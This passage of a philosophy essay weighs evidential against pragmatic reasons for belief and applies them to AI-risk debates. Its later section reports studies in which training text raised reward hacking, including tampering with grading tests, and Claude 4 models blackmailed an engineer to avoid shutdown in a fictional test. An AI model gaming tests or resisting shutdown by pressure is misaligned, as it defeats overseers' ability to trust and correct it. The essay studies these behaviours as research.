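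Equal Treatment does not justify wishful thinking. Rinard might wish that she would sprout wings if she jumped off her roof, but it would be disastrous for her to believe it. The principle does imply, and Rinard accepts, that it could be rational to believe a contradiction if a powerful being promised everyone a life of bliss in return.

A less exotic consequence of Rinard's view is harder to accept. In her 2015 paper, she holds that evidence is a reason for belief only when believing the truth would do someone some good, even if only by satisfying curiosity about the colour of swans in Australia. If someone sees rain falling outside, but has no curiosity about the weather and will gain nothing from being right about it, her view implies that what he sees gives him no reason at all to believe that it is raining. She thinks that few if any real cases are like this, and that her verdict on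 them is correct. But most people would surely think that he is making a mistake if he believes it is dry.

Rinard's position has changed little since then, though she has applied it to different questions. Her 2015 paper is about reasons, and her 2017 paper is about rationality. In her 2018 paper, she argued that people should answer "What should I believe?" in the same way as "What should I do?" She also allowed there that "rational" may have a common meaning on which a rational person always follows the evidence, but she thinks people should not always be rational in that sense.

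In the 2018 paper, Rinard also argues against the common evidentialist view that Anna should perhaps visit the hypnotist but should not believe what he implants, because Anna cannot follow both pieces of advice. Some evidentialists avoid this objection by saying only that a person should *try* to believe, since one can try and fail. Rinard replies with a story about two mines, each with hundreds of trapped miners. A billionaire will rescue the miners in each mine only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even. Neither captain has evidence either way. Captain Merriweather tries to believe it and succeeds, and his miners live. Captain Bellwether tries and fails, and his miners die. On the view that the captains should try to believe but should not believe, Bellwether did everything he should have done, while Merriweather did something he should not have done.

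This seems the wrong way round. An evidentialist can fairly reply that people admire Merriweather for his effort and are glad of the result, and that neither reaction makes his belief a good one. But the evidentialist would be mistaken to say that believing without evidence was a small fault, outweighed by the lives saved. If the lives saved can outweigh the lack of evidence in deciding what he should believe, then they are a reason for believing.

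### Belief, fear and regret

Singh's *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief* answers the charge that evidentialists need a special theory for belief. Rinard compares belief with states such as wearing a raincoat, playing with a dog and mowing the lawn. Singh points out that these all come about through a person's actions. If someone put a raincoat on you while you slept, it would be odd to call your wearing it rational or irrational. Belief is more like fear, hope or regret, because people can form beliefs in direct response to evidence, without first performing an action.

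Singh holds that each of these attitudes has its own standard of correctness. Fear is correct if its object is dangerous, and a belief is correct if it is true. A reward for fearing a kitten would make the fear profitable but not rational. Regret can be a rational response to something regrettable even if it does no good. Singh suggests that, in general, only considerations bearing on whether an attitude is correct can determine whether it is rational. For belief, those considerations are evidence. An evidentialist can therefore treat belief the same way as fear and regret.

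Singh admits that this is unlikely to convert a pragmatist, but it weakens Rinard's appeal to simplicity, because both sides now have a general theory that doesn't treat belief as an exception. Rinard also extends her theory to the emotions. In the 2018 paper she suggests that someone who has done wrong should avoid feeling guilty if the guilt would lead to a debilitating depression that helps nobody. Singh could say that the guilt would be rational but harmful. The main disagreement is whether this answers the person who asks, "Should I feel guilty?" Rinard thinks it does not, because the person is asking what to feel, all things considered.

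Singh's argument also establishes less than evidentialism as defined here, because it concerns only what makes a belief rational. Singh notes that someone could accept it and still hold that benefits are reasons of some other kind. On that view, the patient's belief might be irrational even though she had a good reason to hold it.

### Weighing evidence against benefits

If benefits and evidence are both reasons for belief, there should be some way to weigh them against each other. Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, argues that there is no plausible way to do so, because the two work differently when the reasons on each side are equally strong. Suppose two equally reliable friends have counted the books in Berker's office. One says that the number is odd and the other that it is even. With the evidence balanced, you should suspend judgement.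 Now suppose you have no such reports, but Berker offers you $1,000 to believe that the number is odd, or the same to believe that it is even. If money is a reason for belief, you may believe either, but you should not suspend judgement, because that would earn you nothing.

Suppose each of these reasons has a strength of 10. In both the case of the two friends and the case of the money, believing "odd" has a total of 10, believing "even" has 10 and suspending judgement has 0. A rule that compares only the totals must therefore give the same answer in both cases, but the right answers are different. Berker concludes that the money is really a reason for an action, getting yourself to believe. When reasons for actions are tied, as with two equally good routes home, you may choose either.

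One possible solution, which Berker adapts from Mark Schroeder, is that balanced evidence creates an extra reason to suspend judgement. If that reason has a strength of 11, there is most reason to suspend judgement in the case of the two friends. Berker objects that it is mysterious why the extra reason should always be stronger than the evidence on either side, and that the solution seems to count the same evidence twice.

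It also implies that more evidence that a number is odd can make it right to believe that the number is even. Suppose a demon will cause terrible suffering if you believe "odd", and you have evidence of strength 5 for "even". You should believe "even". If you then get equally strong evidence for "odd", the extra reason appears and you should suspend judgement. If you then get much more evidence for "odd", the evidence is no longer balanced, so the extra reason disappears. You still shouldn't believe "odd", because of the demon, but "even" beats suspending by 5 to 0, so you should believe "even" again.

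This is a serious problem for anyone who adds up strengths in this way. A pragmatist can do better with the formula philosophers have drawn from James's two commandments. Let a true belief be worth 1, a false one −3, and suspending judgement 0. The evidence determines how probable each answer is, instead of adding strength to one side. When the evidence is balanced, believing either answer is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so suspending judgement is best. If each belief also earns a reward worth 10, both are worth 9 and suspending is still worth 0, so you may believe either. The same calculation gives the right answer in both of Berker's cases.

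It also handles the demon case. As the probability of "odd" rises from 10% to 50% to 90%, the value of believing "even" falls from 0.6 to −1 to −2.6. Once that value drops below the value of suspending judgement, it stays below as "odd" becomes more probable. Berker himself thinks ties in evidence differ from ties between actions because suspending judgement is an alternative to believing or disbelieving, and nothing in action corresponds to it. The sum also relies on this alternative being available.

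The sum does conflict with another of Berker's judgements. Suppose you could earn $1,000 for suspending judgement and slightly more for believing "odd". Berker thinks the extra money needed to justify believing "odd" depends on how strong the balanced evidence is. In the sum, the extra money needed is the same however strong the evidence is, because two vague hints and two careful counts both leave the probability at 50%. A pragmatist would have to reject Berker's judgement or complicate the sum, but this is a much smaller difficulty than the one about the demon.

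If the patient believes that she will live, her chance of survival is 20% and the accuracy value of her belief is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. If she believes that she will die, her chance of survival is 5% and the value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8. Believing that she will live loses her 3 units of accuracy and raises her chance of survival by 15 percentage points. She should believe that she will live unless she cares about being right far more than most people do.

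This approach is a form of *pluralist pragmatism*, the view that there are both evidential and pragmatic reasons for belief. Unlike Rinard, a pluralist can say that the man who sees the rain has a reason to believe it is raining even if he gains nothing else by it. Pluralism also differs from the view that a belief needs more evidence when the stakes are high, a distinction Leary (2021) draws in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*. On that view, a cook may need stronger evidence that a cake contains no nuts when a guest has a dangerous allergy, but the danger is not itself a reason for or against the belief. That view would not help the patient, because she already has too little evidence and high stakes would only increase the amount she needs.

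Leary sets out a further puzzle for pluralists in *Epistemic Reasons for Action*. If accuracy is valuable in itself, it should give people reasons to act as well as to believe, such as a reason to go to the library and look something up. Yet such reasons seem to count for a great deal in deciding what to believe and very little in deciding what to do. A pluralist might answer that most actions take time and money and affect other people, so accuracy is seldom the main thing at stake, while little else is at stake in most beliefs, such as one about the number of books in an office. The patient's belief is unusual because her life may depend on it, and cases like hers are also the ones where it is most tempting to let something other than evidence count.

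## Good and bad consequences in arguments about AI risk

Some researchers fear that AI systems far more capable than people will escape human control and kill everyone, while others think this very unlikely. Both sides appeal to consequences as well as evidence, and it is easy to lose track of whether a consequence is meant to support a belief, an action or a way of speaking.

### Large stakes

In April 2026 the writer Cory Doctorow spoke at an event in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the techniques behind today's AI. Bengio said that because superhuman AI might do terrible harm, it would be irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow (2026), in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, calls this argument "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager". Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had explained this criticism in 2023, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. On the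 reasoning they criticize, extinction is infinitely bad, so any probability above zero makes it more important than every lesser problem.

Doctorow adds that nobody making this wager could ever find out that they had lost. He says people have spent more than $1.4 trillion without producing a superhuman machine, and the enthusiasts ask for more. But that money went into building AI rather than guarding against it, so his objection works better against the investors than against Bengio.

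Bengio's argument also asks for something different from Pascal's. Pascal's reader has to acquire a belief, because the prize goes to believers. A safety test on an AI system works just as well if the person running it expects the system to pass. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000, and a precaution costing 1 would prevent it. Then

expected loss without the precaution = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10,

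so the precaution is well worth its price. It would be worth it even if it removed only a fifth of the risk, for a saving of 2. But the disaster still has a 99% chance of not happening, and anyone who believes that it will happen is going against the evidence. If the disaster would cost a million instead, the expected loss rises to 10,000 and the probability stays at 1%. Bengio seems to reason in this way himself. "Even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" is unacceptable to him, he told Wiblin (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, and he concludes that researchers should try several approaches to safety at once.

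People worried about AI risk also deny that the probability is tiny. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None said that the chance was one in a sextillion but that the problem was still worth working on because so many future lives were at stake. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of Americans in prison. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives no figure. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he denied that general arguments show that *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, is inevitable "or even probable", but he still called it a real risk.

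The sceptics quoted here give no figures either. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". Doctorow says he is not worried about it at all, because he doesn't think current techniques will lead to intelligence.

Brennan's informal survey is weak evidence about the risk itself, because the people who take jobs in AI safety are those who find the danger convincing, and Brennan admits that they may influence one another. But it is much better evidence about what these people think, which is what matters for the charge that they are acting on a tiny probability.

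Richards and colleagues also argue that if extinction were a plausible risk, it would make sense to stop all AI research or even bomb the data centres. They suspect that most AI researchers would reject such measures, and infer that these researchers must really think extinction very unlikely. But a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may oppose bombing because it would kill people and probably wouldn't work. How unwelcome a policy is also has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

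Elliott Thornley (2026), in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, thinks that both sides are arguing about the probability of disaster when they should be arguing about the probability that one person's action would prevent it. A gamble like the one Bostrom's mugger offers is suspicious because one's own action has only a tiny chance of making a difference, and a disaster can be likely even though one person can do almost nothing about it. In the example above, a government that could halve the risk would save 5 for a cost of 1. Someone who could lower the risk by only one in a million would save 0.001, so the same cost would be worthwhile for her only if the disaster would cost more than a million. Thornley thinks that one person's chance of averting a catastrophe is not so small.

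### Comfort, despair and motivation

Each side also accuses the other of believing what suits it. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare hopeful predictions about superhuman AI to the claim that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. Anyone could invent hundreds of stories leading to this outcome, they say, but it would be "wishful thinking" to expect any of them to come true. Doctorow calls worry about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". Amodei, who runs an AI company, complains that some people think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way".

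A speaker's motive is a good reason to give less weight to a claim made without an argument. If an executive simply says that his product is safe, his interest in selling it matters a great deal. If he gives an argument, people can assess it whatever his motives are. The argument about the whales depends on whether good outcomes are such a small target. Amodei replies that the pessimists have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument" for proof, and that AI systems have repeatedly behaved in ways nobody predicted from first principles. The two sides disagree about evidence, so neither side's hopes or fears can settle the dispute.

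Hope can still be a reason to act. Amodei says he wrote an earlier essay on the benefits of AI because people needed "something inspiring to fight for". This is a sensible reason to describe a good future, and readers can work towards that future without thinking it likely.

It is more doubtful that a safety researcher should *believe* that all will be well because the belief would make her work harder. Rinard would count the extra work as a reason for the belief, just as she counts the patient's better chance of survival. But the researcher's belief also guides her decisions about other people's safety, as the shipowner's did. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1%, as before, but she has talked herself into believing it is 0.05%. She will put the expected loss at 0.5 and refuse to pay 1 for a precaution that would save 10. Despair can lead to the same mistake, because someone sure that nothing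 will prevent the disaster sees no point in paying for precautions.

### Expecting a race

Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He presumably means that it is false because people can still avoid disaster, and self-fulfilling because they will stop trying if they become convinced that they can't.

Critics make a similar point about the supposed race between the United States and China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has warned that if China takes the lead in AI, it will force American companies to hand over their users' data. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that such warnings create "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". The warnings are aimed at officials in Washington, but Chinese leaders hear them too and may decide that they must not fall behind. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington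 an AI race*, the largest technology companies now promote the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

As with James's train passengers, the effect depends on what many people expect. An American official who learns that China's leaders expect a race has evidence that there will be one. If she also thinks that talk of a race makes it worse, she has a reason not to add to the talk. She can believe that a race is likely and decline to say so in a speech without contradicting herself.

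Some self-fulfilling expectations are meant to do good. A list on the forum LessWrong, *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, includes the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper describes a balance between states that would hold without long treaty negotiations, provided all the states recognised their situation. Whether they would recognise it is an empirical question, and the appeal of such a balance is not evidence that it already exists.

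### Training text about misbehaving AI

Another worry is that writing about dangerous AI could make AI dangerous. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Its developers then train it further to be a useful assistant, a stage known as *post-training*. Because the internet has many stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people, a model might learn that AI systems behave this way.

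In January 2025, Anthropic researchers tested a version of this idea on *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing what was asked. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents that said Anthropic's model, Claude, often does this but contained no examples of it. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents saying that Claude never does it lowered the rate to 3.5%. Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that grade a program.

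Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four small models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a good and a bad option, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The added documents, about 1% of the training text, dealt with situations like those in some of the questions but not in the others. Before post-training, the models chose the bad option at these rates:

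| Training text | Questions like the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misbehaving AI therefore made a small difference on questions similar to those they covered, and no difference on other questions. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The good examples had a much larger and more lasting effect. Removing text about AI also helped, but the filter removed most discussion of AI, both good and bad, so this result doesn't show that warnings in particular do harm.

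In March 2026 OpenAI trained a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, on the same documents and then trained it to reason. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the documents still shifted the model's answers to questions like Tice's in the expected direction, but by less. In more realistic tests, where the model worked as an agent on tasks such as coding, it behaved about equally well on average whether it had been trained on documents about good AI, documents about bad AI, or neither.

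*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that such training can be fragile even when it works. The training documents were about a fictional shipping business, not misbehaving AI. A model trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter instead of maximising profit made the choice the charter required 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 2% of the examples in its later training favoured profit.

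Anthropic has nevertheless blamed such text for the behavior of its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as tracing this mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." In the research behind the claim, *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a model on stories about admirable AI and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This shows that good text helps, but not that bad text caused the blackmail, since the researchers added no bad text and a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

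In all these experiments the text causes the effect, whether or not anyone believes it. A novelist who finds killer robots absurd contributes as much to the training data as a researcher who fears them, and someone who worries in silence contributes nothing. So the results could be a reason for people to publish less, or for companies to choose their training text more carefully. They give nobody a reason to think the danger is small, because if warnings did make AI systems worse, the danger would be greater.

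A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, used the result of Hu and colleagues to argue for publishing less. The AI Futures Project, which wrote a widely read scenario of AI takeover, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", that post-training matters more, and that companies can filter their models' training data. Filtering seems like the better remedy because it leaves people free to warn one another.

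### Warnings and violence

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder. The authorities say he had written about AI's risk to humanity and had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman, according to *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (Associated Press, 2026). *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes court documents in which he writes of "our impending extinction". A federal complaint also accuses him of trying to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters and of carrying a list of other AI executives (Fortune, 2026). No court had yet tested these accusations.

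Semafor (2026) reported that Altman linked the attack to "great anxiety" about AI and granted that there was good reason for the fear. The accused had apparently followed PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the development of more powerful AI. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), the group replied that it is strictly nonviolent and that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to express them.

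The argument about tone began before the attack. In January, Amodei criticised "sensationalistic" voices for demanding extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, though he was worried about a political backlash, not violence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly".

A single attack is weak evidence that warnings encourage violence. The man's reported writings suggest that fear of extinction motivated him, but many people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone, and it is hard to know whether calmer warnings would have changed what he did. Believing that extinction is likely also doesn't commit anyone to violence. Killing an executive is murder, and it would be very unlikely to stop an industry that many companies and governments are building.

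If warnings do make violence somewhat more likely, that would be a reason to choose words carefully, condemn violence, and tell frightened people what they can lawfully do. But it wouldn't affect how likely extinction is, and it would be a poor reason to misstate the risk. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a disaster costing 1,000 should be willing to pay up to 100 to prevent it. If she tells the public that the chance is 0.1% to keep them calm, people who believe her will refuse to pay more than 1. She also shouldn't tell them that everyone is going to die, because that would frighten them and, by her own estimate, is probably false.
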